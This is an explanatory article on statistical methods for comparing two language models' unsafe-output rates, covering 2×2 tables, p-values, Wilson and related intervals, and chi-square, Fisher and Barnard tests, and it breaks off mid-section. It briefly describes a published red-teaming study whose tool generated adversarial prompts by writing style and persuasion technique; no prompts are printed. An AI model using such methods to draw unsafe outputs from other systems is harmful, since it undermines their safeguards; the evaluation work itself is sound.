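# Comparing the Unsafe-Output Rates of Two Language Models with Chi-Square Tests, Risk Ratios and Wilson Intervals

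## Unsafe-output rates and the 2×2 table

The unsafe-output rate of a language model is the share of its outputs, on a stated set of prompts, that a judge labels unsafe. Developers publish this rate, or the share of acceptable outputs, when they release a model, and outside researchers use such rates to compare models from different companies. A comparison of two models uses four counts, the numbers of unsafe and safe outputs from each model. The analyst uses these counts to assess whether the models differ and by how much. The methods are standard in medicine and other fields that compare proportions. They include the chi-square test, which checks whether the counts are compatible with equal rates, the risk ratio, which is one rate divided by the other, and the Wilson interval, which gives a range around a single rate.

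Evaluators of language models have been slow to adopt these tools. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a methods paper from Anthropic, Miller (2024) described an industry habit of printing the best score in bold without necessarily testing it for statistical significance. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software library for comparing evaluation results, similarly criticizes much of the field for treating noisy estimates as exact measurements.

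### From prompts to four counts

To measure a model's unsafe-output rate, the analyst sends it a set of prompts, and a judge labels each output safe or unsafe according to a policy. People can do the judging, but with thousands of outputs the judge is often another language model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (a system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) describes using grading models to check outputs against OpenAI's policies. The metric, not_unsafe, is the share of outputs that pass, so a score of 0.90 corresponds to an unsafe-output rate of 10%.

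Each output ends up with one label. In an invented example, model A produces 48 unsafe outputs on 300 prompts and model B produces 30 on 300.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total | Unsafe-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 48 | 252 | 300 | 16% |
| Model B | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |
| Both | 78 | 522 | 600 | 13% |

Statisticians call this a 2×2 table because its main cells are four counts, one for each combination of model and label. The other cells are sums and percentages. Model A's unsafe-output rate is 6 percentage points higher than model B's.

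The table doesn't record how severe an output is, so an insulting joke and a working recipe for a poison each add one to the same cell. The counts also include any mistakes by the judge.

### Sampling error, tests and intervals

The 16% is a sample rate, measured on 300 particular outputs. The analyst usually wants the true rate, the share of unsafe outputs that model A would give over the whole supply of prompts from which the 300 came. Miller calls that supply a hypothetical, infinite super-population and treats the prompts used as a random draw from it. A different draw would give a different sample rate. Running the same 300 prompts again could also change the rate, because a language model normally picks its words with some randomness. According to *evalci*, two runs of a single model sometimes differ by more than the published scores of two competing models.

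The standard error is how far the sample rate typically falls from the true rate because of sampling alone. For labels with only two values, Miller gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the sample rate and n is the number of prompts. For model A this is √(0.16 × 0.84 / 300) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, and for model B it is 1.7 points. Because the formula takes the square root of n, halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts. The standard error of the gap between the models combines both errors and is √(2.1² + 1.7²), or about 2.7 points. The observed gap of 6 points is a little over twice its standard error.

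A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that A and B have the same true rate. The p-value is the probability, if the true rates were equal, of getting data at least as far from equality as those observed. For the table above, the chi-square test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so if the true rates were equal, roughly 3 studies in 100 would show a gap at least this large in either direction. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a significance level, by convention 0.05, and a result counts as statistically significant if its p-value is at or below that level. The difference between A and B is therefore significant at the conventional level.

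People misread p-values so often that statisticians have published lists of the errors. The most common error is to read a p-value of 0.03 as a 3% chance that the models are equally unsafe. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so it cannot yield a probability for that hypothesis. For the same reason, 0.03 is not the probability that chance alone produced the gap. The calculation also assumes a sound study. An analyst who tries five prompt sets and reports the one with the smallest p-value can easily get 0.03 from two identical models.

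A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of a difference, which is one of six principles the American Statistical Association set out in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). With 35,000 prompts per model, rates of 10.5% and 10.0% would give about the same p-value as the 16% and 10% in the example, though few people would choose a model based on a difference of half a percentage point. A large p-value does not prove that the two rates are equal. If model A had given 40 unsafe outputs instead of 48, the p-value would be about 0.20, but A's estimated rate would still be 3.3 percentage points above B's.

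A confidence interval estimates the size of the rate as a range, using a method designed to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For model A, the Wilson method gives about 12% to 21%. Greenland and colleagues explain that an analyst can find an interval by testing candidate values one after another and keeping those with a p-value above 0.05. For model A, the analyst would keep a true rate of 13% but reject 25%.

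Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If a thousand teams each drew 300 prompts from the same source and computed a 95% interval for model A, about 950 of the intervals should contain A's true rate, provided that the method works as claimed and its assumptions hold. The 95% describes the method, not the probability that the true rate lies between 12% and 21%, since that particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, but that a high proportion still overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value. The interval also covers only sampling error, so it does not widen to account for a judge's labeling errors or for prompts drawn from the wrong source.

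### Which prompts the rate describes

A model's true unsafe-output rate is always defined for a particular population of prompts. The same model has one rate on questions from schoolchildren and another on prompts that security researchers wrote to break it, so a careful analyst names the population.

Sometimes the population is just the prompt set itself. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the benchmark, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The standard error above applies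 to the wider population of prompts and is too large for an analyst who cares only about those 300.

The wider universe of similar prompts can still be very far from everyday use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for one model on two populations. On prompts chosen to be difficult, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment, which is an unsafe-output rate of about 18%. On conversations that broadly represent recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns would potentially violate its harassment policy. The two numbers come from different pipelines and count different units, so their ratio should not be taken literally. But no one could have predicted the second from the first, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic. In its July 2026 card for its voice models, OpenAI gave a similar warning about its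 spoken test prompts, because it had aimed them at the areas where it expected its models to do worst.

The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models handled badly. A prompt set built from model A's past failures will tend to make A look worse than model B, even if the two do equally well on fresh prompts. And the model with the lower unsafe-output rate on adversarial prompts may have the higher rate in ordinary use.

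### Separate prompt sets and shared prompts

An analyst can test two models on separate sets of prompts or on the same set. With separate sets, the analyst draws each model's prompts independently from the same source, because otherwise a difference in the unsafe-output rates may come from a difference in the prompts. In a paired design, both models receive the same prompts.

The basic methods assume that outputs are independent, meaning that once the model is known, the label of one output does not help predict the label of another. Separate random sets of prompts come close to meeting this assumption. In a paired design, where both models receive the same prompts, a difficult prompt may well elicit unsafe outputs from both. This breaks the assumption but also allows a more precise comparison, prompt by prompt. The 2×2 table does not show which prompts elicited unsafe outputs from both models.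 Its counts of 48 and 30 are the same whether all 30 prompts that elicited unsafe outputs from B also did so from A, or none of them did. The example therefore assumes that models A and B each received their own 300 prompts.

Independence can also fail within a single set. A set of 300 prompts that reword 30 questions carries less information than 300 unrelated prompts, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of one question as a cluster.

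### A published comparison: o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, January 2025) compared a pre-release beta of OpenAI's o3-mini with the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers used their own testing tool, ASTRAL, in which a language model writes prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers. The prompts cover every combination of 6 writing styles, 5 persuasion techniques and 14 safety categories, with 3 prompts for each combination, or 1,260 in all. ASTRAL generated them in November 2024 with access to live news, and many refer to that year's US elections. Both models received the same prompts, so the design is paired.

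The judge was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which labelled each output safe, unsafe or unknown. The team then read every output labelled unsafe or unknown and decided whether it was unsafe, and three authors discussed borderline cases until they agreed. They did not read the outputs labelled safe, because there were too many, so unsafe outputs that GPT-3.5 missed stayed in the safe column for both models.

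| | o3-mini (beta) | DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's label: safe | 1,236 | 1,096 |
| Judge's label: unsafe | 20 | 161 |
| Judge's label: unknown | 4 | 3 |
| Unsafe after human review | 15 | 151 |
| Unsafe-output rate | 1.19% | 11.98% |

Arrieta and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 produced "significantly more unsafe responses", but they report no test, p-value or interval to support "significantly". The omission does little harm to the conclusion because the gap is 10.8 points and its standard error is about 1 point by the formula for separate sets. That formula ignores the pairing and any similarity among prompts from the same part of the grid, but even if the standard error were three times as large, the gap would still be more than three standard errors. The omission would matter more if the gap were only 2 or 3 points.

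DeepSeek-R1's 11.98% unsafe-output rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts, which included 210 in each of six writing styles. In the counts by style that Arrieta and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1 gave 54 unsafe outputs (26%) on prompts with technical terms and 6 (3%) on prompts in slang. The overall rate weights the six styles equally, but real users would not use them equally often. The counts also leave out severity. Arrieta and colleagues judged DeepSeek-R1's unsafe outputs to be more severe than o3-mini's, many of which they considered borderline.

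A harder problem is that the table compares o3-mini together with its safeguards to DeepSeek-R1 more or less alone. OpenAI's programming interface rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the team counted these rejections as safe. DeepSeek-R1 ran on the team's own server, and the team mentions no such filter there. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and say that they assessed o3-mini at the level of the whole system and could not switch the safeguard off.

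Comparing whole systems, filter included, suits a company choosing between OpenAI's interface and a bare copy of DeepSeek-R1. It doesn't suit a researcher who wants to know which model had the better safety training, because a filter can go in front of any model. The counts allow a rough check on how much this matters. On the 695 prompts that got through the filter, o3-mini gave 15 unsafe outputs, or 2.2%. To match DeepSeek-R1's total of 151 without the filter, it would have needed another 136 on the 565 blocked prompts, a rate of 24%, which is eleven times its rate on the rest. That seems unlikely, but the filter presumably caught the more blatant prompts, and the study could not observe how o3-mini would have responded to those.

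The team had earlier run the same prompts on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when OpenAI's interface had no such safeguard. The judge flagged 59 and 79 outputs respectively, against 161 for DeepSeek-R1 before human review. This indirect evidence makes a real difference between the models more plausible but doesn't settle the question, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models from o3-mini. All of these numbers describe systems from early 2025 or before, one of them a beta, so they are no guide to what either company offers now.

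## Wilson confidence intervals for each model's rate

Arrieta and colleagues published no confidence interval for o3-mini's unsafe-output rate of 1.19%, but an analyst can compute one from the number of unsafe outputs and the number of prompts. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, works badly when unsafe outputs are rare, as they often are in safety testing. The Wilson interval, which Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927, fixes most of the problem with a little more arithmetic.

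In the formulas below, p̂ is the sample rate, p is the true rate and n is the number of prompts. The multiplier z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

### The Wald interval and rare events

The Wald interval is the sample rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors:

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This gives 11.9% to 20.1% for model A and 6.6% to 13.4% for model B.

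The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that sample rates from many large studies follow a roughly normal distribution around the true rate. It also estimates the standard error from the sample rate itself, which works poorly when the count of unsafe outputs is small. If a model gives no unsafe outputs on 300 prompts, then p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 300 prompts can't prove that the model is never unsafe. With 2 unsafe outputs, the interval runs from −0.3% to 1.6%, which includes impossible negative rates.

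*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) is a position paper on error bars for language model evaluations (CLT stands for central limit theorem). It shows that the Wald interval's lower limit falls below zero whenever the sample rate is above zero but less than 1/(1 + n/z²). For 300 prompts that threshold is about 1.3%, so counts of 1, 2 and 3 all produce negative lower limits. In real results from a tool-use benchmark with only 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others went outside the range from 0% to 100%.

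An analyst will notice a negative limit but can't detect low coverage from a single study. Suppose a model's true unsafe-output rate is 1%. A sample of 300 prompts will then contain 0 or 1 unsafe outputs about 20% of the time. The Wald interval for 0 is just the point 0%, and the interval for 1 ends at 0.99%, so both miss the true rate. The binomial probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain 1% add up to a coverage of 80%, instead of the intended 95%.

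### Deriving the Wilson interval

A confidence interval contains the candidate true rates that a test does not reject. For the Wald interval, that test uses one standard error for all candidates, calculated from p̂. But if the true rate were 20%, sample rates would vary by the standard error that belongs to 20%, whatever p̂ turned out to be. A score test uses the standard error of the candidate under test, and the Wilson interval is the set of candidates that a score test keeps. A candidate p stays in if

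|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

For model A, the candidate rates 12% and 20% are both 4 points from the sample rate of 16%. At 12%, the standard error is 1.88 points, and 1.96 times that is 3.7 points, so the test rejects 12%. At 20%, the standard error is 2.31 points, and 1.96 times that is 4.5 points, so the test does not reject 20%.

To find the limits without trying every candidate, the analyst squares both sides:

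(p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying by n and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic inequality:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² ≤ 0

As a function of p, the left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is at or below zero between its two roots. The quadratic formula gives those roots, which are the limits of the interval:

centre = (np̂ + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z√(np̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

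Since z² is 3.84, the centre for model A is (48 + 1.92)/303.84, or 16.4%. The half-width is 1.96 × √(40.32 + 0.96)/303.84, or 4.1 points, and the interval is 12.3% to 20.6%. For model B, the centre is 10.5%, the half-width is 3.4 points and the interval is 7.1% to 13.9%.

The centre of the Wilson interval is the rate the analyst would get after adding 1.92 imaginary unsafe outputs and 1.92 imaginary safe ones to the data. This makes it a weighted average of the sample rate and 50%. The sample rate has 98.7% of the weight with 300 prompts, but only 84% with 20. The sample rate is still the estimate to report, so model A's result is 16%, with an interval of 12.3% to 20.6%.

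Because the centre has moved, the interval is asymmetric around the sample rate. Model A's interval extends 3.7 points below 16% and 4.6 points above it. For rates below 50%, the upper side is always longer. An analyst who uses the Wald interval for a rare kind of unsafe output will therefore tend to understate how high the true rate could be.

For o3-mini's 15 unsafe outputs on 1,260 prompts, the Wilson interval is 0.7% to 2.0%, and the Wald interval is 0.6% to 1.8%. For DeepSeek-R1's 151 unsafe outputs, the Wilson interval is 10.3% to 13.9%. These intervals assume that the final labels are correct and that the prompts are independent, although ASTRAL generated the prompts in related groups of three.

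### No unsafe outputs in 300 prompts

When a model gives no unsafe outputs, the centre and half-width of the Wilson interval are equal, so the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). With 300 prompts, the upper limit is 3.84/303.84, or about 1.3%. A model that gave no unsafe outputs on 300 prompts could therefore still give around 12,600 on a million prompts from the same source.

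When a model produces no unsafe outputs, a common shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 1% for 300 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no unsafe outputs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, where p is the model's unsafe-output rate. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives 0.99%. This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

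The rule of three gives a lower figure than Wilson mainly because it is one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side. After a count of zero, the lower limit is 0 and cannot be too high, so the upper limit is in effect a 97.5% limit. Setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰ to 2.5% instead of 5% gives p ≈ 1.2%, close to Wilson's 1.3%. The remaining gap comes from Wilson's normal approximation.

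Either figure is acceptable if the analyst says which one it is. The two-sided limit suits a table that also shows two-sided intervals for other models, while the one-sided limit suits a claim such as "the rate is below 1%". For a one-sided limit after a count of zero, the exact calculation is safer than Wilson's formula. Putting the one-sided multiplier, 1.645, into z²/(n + z²) gives 0.89%, which is too low. If the true rate were 0.95%, 5.7% of samples of 300 would contain no unsafe outputs, and for those samples the 0.89% limit would be below the true rate.

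### Clopper–Pearson, Agresti–Coull and Bayesian intervals

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit for model A is the true rate at which 48 or more unsafe outputs would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which 48 or fewer would. Statisticians call this method exact because its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, as long as the outputs are independent. Coverage is often well above 95%, which makes the interval wider. For model A, it is 8.6 percentage points wide, compared with 8.3 for the Wilson interval.

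The Agresti–Coull interval is a simplification of Wilson's. It adds the same imaginary outputs, 1.92 unsafe and 1.92 safe, and applies the Wald formula to the enlarged sample. A popular version rounds these to two of each, which makes the calculation easy to do by hand. Without rounding, the interval has the same centre as Wilson's and is never narrower. Its lower limit can be negative, as it is when the count of unsafe outputs is zero.

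A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about the true rate before seeing the data. The usual neutral choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x unsafe outputs on n prompts, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. For model A these are 49 and 253, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 12.3% to 20.6%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. That probability is credible only if the prior is, and few people who test a commercial chatbot think an unsafe-output rate of 90% is as likely as one of 1%.

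| Method | Model A (48 of 300) | Model B (30 of 300) | 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 11.9% to 20.1% | 6.6% to 13.4% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 12.3% to 20.6% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 0% to 1.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 12.0% to 20.6% | 6.8% to 14.0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Agresti–Coull | 12.3% to 20.6% | 7.1% to 14.0% | −0.3% to 1.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 12.3% to 20.6% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 0.01% to 1.2% |

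The choice of method hardly matters for models A and B, because even the Wald limits are within a percentage point of the others. It matters much more as the true rate falls. The next table shows how often each method's 95% interval would contain the true rate in repeated samples of 300 prompts, calculated from binomial probabilities. The last column uses a true rate of 0.056%, OpenAI's estimate for harassment in recent GPT-5.5 traffic.

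| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.056% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 94% | 80% | 15% |
| Wilson | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Agresti–Coull | 96% | 97% | over 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96% | 97% | 85% |

Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall well short at particular rates. At a true rate of 0.056%, a sample of 300 usually has no unsafe outputs, and the Wilson interval then contains the true rate. But about one sample in seven has an unsafe output, and a single one raises the interval's lower limit to 0.059%, just above the true rate. An analyst who needs guaranteed coverage for very rare outputs should use the wider Clopper–Pearson interval, though 300 prompts are too few to estimate such a low rate precisely with either method.

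In a 1998 paper in *Statistics in Medicine*, Robert Newcombe compared seven methods for a single proportion and also favoured Wilson over Wald. The Wilson interval's coverage was consistently closer to the target.

### Simulated language model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues tested several of these methods on simulated evaluations, where the true rate is known and coverage can be counted. They drew 100 true rates at random from 0% to 100%. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then built intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Five repetitions with different random seeds gave nearly identical coverage.

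They labeled answers correct or incorrect, but the arithmetic is the same for unsafe and safe. For a single rate, they compared Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals. The bootstrap resamples the observed data thousands of times and uses the spread of the results as the interval. The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than stated, and the shortfall was largest in the smallest datasets. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated coverage at all four dataset sizes, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

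Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models that answer independently, as A and B do in the example. Wald-type intervals for the difference between the two rates again had coverage far below the target in small datasets. For the odds ratio, they tested intervals derived from Fisher's exact test, a method for small 2×2 tables. These intervals were much too wide. With 10 questions per model, 17% of them were infinitely wide, and with 100 questions 1.9% still were. Bayesian intervals came close to the target for both measures. The study did not test Newcombe's interval for a difference, which combines two Wilson intervals, so it provides no evidence that a Bayesian interval would be better than Newcombe's. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that Newcombe's interval is better than the Wald-type interval but describe it as harder to implement.

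For paired comparisons, the simulation made the two models' results correlated, usually positively. Every non-Bayesian method tested did badly on small datasets. A Bayesian method that models the correlation did best. It draws 10,000 combinations of two true rates and a correlation from the prior, then weights each combination by how well it explains the observed pairs. A simpler Bayesian method that ignores the pairing was a reasonable substitute, though its intervals are generally wider.

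The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and then analysed the data with a uniform prior. When the prior matches the distribution of the true rates, a 95% Bayesian interval must have 95% coverage on average, so the good result for single rates was guaranteed. Wilson's interval does not use a prior, so it did not benefit from this match.

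Further runs in the paper's appendix are more informative because they keep the uniform prior but draw the true rates from different distributions. One set of runs used rates that averaged about 17% and mostly lay between 10% and 24%, close to the range of models A and B. With the mismatched prior, the Bayesian intervals for a single rate were too wide in small datasets, but this problem faded quickly as the datasets grew. Their coverage was generally no lower than that of the Wald intervals. The extra runs for paired comparisons varied the models' true rates but apparently kept the same assumption about correlation, so they don't show how the paired method performs when that assumption is wrong.

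Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate, and Bayesian intervals for comparisons on small datasets. They agree that the central limit theorem works for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but argue that there is no benefit to risking it because the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large datasets. They decline to name a sample size at which Wald intervals, which rely on the theorem, become safe, because it depends on the context.

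A study with 300 prompts per model is three times the largest size they simulated, so the 92.5% figure does not apply to it. With 300 prompts and a true rate of 10%, the Wald interval's coverage is 94%, and an analyst comparing models A and B would reach much the same conclusions with either Wald or Wilson intervals. At a true rate of 1%, however, the Wald interval's coverage is only 80%, so 300 prompts are not enough to make it reliable at every rate.

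The simulations apply more directly once the analyst splits the results by category. If 300 prompts are divided evenly among 14 safety categories, each category has about 21. If a model gives 2 unsafe outputs on 21 prompts about weapons, the Wald interval runs from −3% to 22%, while the Wilson interval runs from 3% to 29%. Bowyer and colleagues likewise note that a large benchmark's total number of questions doesn't justify using the central limit theorem on each of its smaller tasks.

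### Computing the interval in Python

Two common Python libraries can calculate the Wilson interval, but neither uses it by default. In SciPy, the call for model A is `binomtest(k=48, n=300).proportion_ci(method='wilson')`. Without the `method` argument, it returns the Clopper–Pearson interval. For the documentation's example of 7 successes in 50 trials, the default interval is 5.8% to 26.7%, while the Wilson interval is 7.0% to 26.2%. A third option, `'wilsoncc'`, adds a continuity correction, which widens the Wilson interval to bring its minimum coverage, rather than its average, close to 95%.

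The equivalent call in statsmodels, a statistics library, is `proportion_confint(48, 300, method='wilson')`. The default method is the Wald interval (`'normal'`), which the function cuts off at 0% and 100%. An analyst with 2 unsafe outputs on 300 prompts would therefore see 0% to 1.6%, with no negative lower limit as a warning. With no unsafe outputs, the default returns 0% to 0%. The development version of statsmodels adds an `alternative` setting for one-sided intervals. With `method='beta'` (Clopper–Pearson), this setting can produce the exact limit of 0.99% that the rule of three approximates.

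## Testing for a difference with the chi-square test

The Wilson intervals describe each model's rate separately. The chi-square test compares the two models by checking whether the four counts in the 2×2 table are compatible with a single shared rate. Karl Pearson published it in 1900, and it is still the usual test for tables of counts. For models A and B it gives a p-value of 0.029. Several closely related tests give values up to 0.039 for the same table, and when unsafe outputs are rare, the tests differ enough to change the conclusion.

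### Expected counts and the χ² statistic

If the two models had the same true rate, the best estimate of it would be the pooled rate, 78 unsafe outputs on 600 prompts, or 13%. At that rate each model would give, on average, 39 unsafe and 261 safe outputs on its 300 prompts. Statisticians call these the expected counts. For each of the four cells, the analyst takes the gap between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it and divides by E:

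χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

| Cell | Observed | Expected | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, unsafe | 48 | 39 | +9 | 2.08 |
| Model A, safe | 252 | 261 | −9 | 0.31 |
| Model B, unsafe | 30 | 39 | −9 | 2.08 |
| Model B, safe | 270 | 261 | +9 | 0.31 |

The unrounded contributions add up to χ² = 4.77. Most of this comes from the unsafe cells, because the gap of 9 between observed and expected counts is larger relative to the 39 expected unsafe outputs than to the 261 expected safe ones.

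The analyst gets a p-value by comparing χ² with the chi-square distribution, which describes how the statistic would vary across repeated studies if the true rates were equal. For a 2×2 table, χ² would be 3.84 or more in 5% of such studies and 4.77 or more in 2.9%, so p is about 0.029.

### One degree of freedom and the z-test

The shape of the chi-square distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary once the totals are known. A 2×2 table has one degree of freedom. With 300 outputs per model and 78 unsafe outputs in all, the 48 in the first cell determines the other three counts by subtraction. This is also why all four gaps between observed and expected counts are the same size.

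A table with r rows and c columns has (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a safety evaluation from Microsoft (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), crosses three grades of relevance with four grades of severity, so its table has six degrees of freedom. If an analyst comparing two models keeps "unknown" as a third label beside safe and unsafe, the table has two degrees of freedom instead of one, and the 5% cut-off rises from 3.84 to 5.99.

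With one degree of freedom, the chi-square distribution is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable, and 3.84 is 1.96 squared. The 2×2 chi-square test is in fact the same test as the two-proportion z-test, which divides the difference between the rates by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis there is only one rate, so the z-test uses the pooled rate p̄ in the standard error:

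z = (p̂A − p̂B) / √(p̄(1 − p̄)(1/nA + 1/nB))

For models A and B, the z statistic is 0.06 / √(0.13 × 0.87 × 2/300) = 0.06/0.02746 = 2.185, and its square is 4.77.

A little algebra shows that the match is no coincidence. Let D be the difference between the two rates, and let both models receive n prompts. Each gap between observed and expected counts is then nD/2, and the expected counts are np̄ and n(1 − p̄), each appearing twice. So

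χ² = (nD/2)² × (2/(np̄) + 2/(n(1 − p̄))) = nD² / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

which is also what z² comes to. The identity holds for unequal numbers of prompts too, with longer algebra.

Some programs compute the standard error from the two separate rates instead of the pooled rate. Here that gives z = 2.19 and p = 0.028, a trivial change, but only the pooled version matches Pearson's test. The pooled version is also a score test, like the one used to derive the Wilson interval.

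Squaring removes the sign, so χ² is the same whether A or B has the higher rate. The p-value of 0.029 is therefore two-sided, counting differences in either direction. An analyst who decided before the study that only one direction mattered can use the z statistic, which keeps its sign, for a one-sided test with half the p-value.

Neither version of the test can reveal a badly designed comparison. Hu and colleagues sent 289 prompts to GPT-4 and 961 different prompts to GPT-5.1, and had people label every response. χ² can be computed from those counts, but the team had not matched the prompts across the two models, and they state that the data do not support an unadjusted comparison. In a separate part of the study, six models answered the same 600 prompts, so the team used McNemar's test, which suits a paired design.

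### Yates's correction and software defaults

Counts are whole numbers, while the chi-square distribution is continuous. In 1934 Frank Yates proposed a continuity correction, which moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected count before squaring the difference. With this correction, the gaps of 9 between observed and expected counts become 8.5, χ² falls to 4.26 and the p-value rises to 0.039.

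Many analysts apply this correction without knowing it. In SciPy, `chi2_contingency([[48, 252], [30, 270]])` returns a corrected statistic of 4.26 with p = 0.039, because the `correction` argument defaults to `True` and takes effect whenever there is one degree of freedom. Setting `correction=False` gives Pearson's original test. R's `chisq.test` has the same default, according to R Documentation's *Pearson's Chi-squared Test for Count Data*, and `correct = FALSE` turns it off. In statsmodels, `proportions_ztest([48, 30], [300, 300])` applies no correction and returns z = 2.185 with p = 0.029.

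For models A and B, both p-values are below 0.05. If model A had given 46 unsafe outputs instead of 48, however, Pearson's test would give p = 0.0495 and the corrected test p = 0.066. Two teams with identical data could then reach opposite conclusions because one used SciPy and the other statsmodels. A report that gives only "chi-square test, p = 0.066" doesn't tell the reader whether the correction was applied.

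Few statisticians who have compared the tests defend the correction. It brings the chi-square p-value close to that of Fisher's exact test, which was useful when Fisher's test was too laborious to do by hand, but a computer now does Fisher's test instantly. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina (2007), in *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials*, compared five tests and found the corrected one always inferior to Fisher's, which they already considered too cautious.

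### Fisher's exact test

Ronald Fisher's test uses exact probabilities instead of the chi-square approximation. It treats the table's row and column totals, called its margins, as fixed. For models A and B, these totals are 300 outputs for each model and 78 unsafe outputs among the 600.

Imagine writing each of the 600 labels on a card, shuffling the cards and dealing 300 to each model. If the models have the same true rate, the observed table is just one such deal. The probability that A receives exactly x of the 78 unsafe cards is

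P(x) = C(300, x) × C(300, 78 − x) / C(600, 78)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution. A could receive any number from 0 to 78, so there are 79 possible tables.

The two-sided p-value is usually the total probability of every table that is no more likely than the observed one. Here those are the tables in which A has either 48 or more unsafe outputs or 30 or fewer. Their total probability is 0.039, almost the same as the p-value with Yates's correction. Other definitions, such as doubling the smaller tail, give the same p-value when both models receive the same number of prompts, because the distribution is then symmetric. Otherwise, the results can differ noticeably.

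Because Fisher's test is exact, it will produce a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of studies when the true rates are equal. The share is often far below 5%, and statisticians call such a test conservative. It gives fewer false alarms than the analyst agreed to accept, but it also misses more real differences.

Part of the reason is that few tables are possible when unsafe outputs are rare. If 6 of 600 outputs are unsafe, the split between the models can only be 0–6, 1–5, 2–4 or 3–3, in either direction, with p-values of 0.030, 0.22, 0.69 and 1. No table has a p-value just under 0.05. The test can reject only when one model has all 6 unsafe outputs, which happens 3% of the time if the rates are equal. With 5 unsafe outputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.061, so the test can never reject.

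The other part is the assumption about the margins. An analyst chooses how many prompts each model receives but not how many outputs will be unsafe. Fixing that total too would take an unusual design, such as asking a judge to pick the 78 worst of the 600 outputs without knowing which model wrote them. SciPy's tutorial *Fisher's exact test* makes the same point with a medical trial, in which the researchers could fix the size of each group but not the number of people who would fall ill.

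### Barnard's, Boschloo's and the N−1 tests

George Barnard proposed an exact test in 1945 that fixes only the number of prompts per model. It considers every table that could then occur, including those with more or fewer unsafe outputs in total. The probability of each table depends on the shared true rate, which is unknown, so the test tries every possible shared rate, calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under each, and takes the largest as the p-value. Taking the largest ensures that a test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, whatever the shared rate is.

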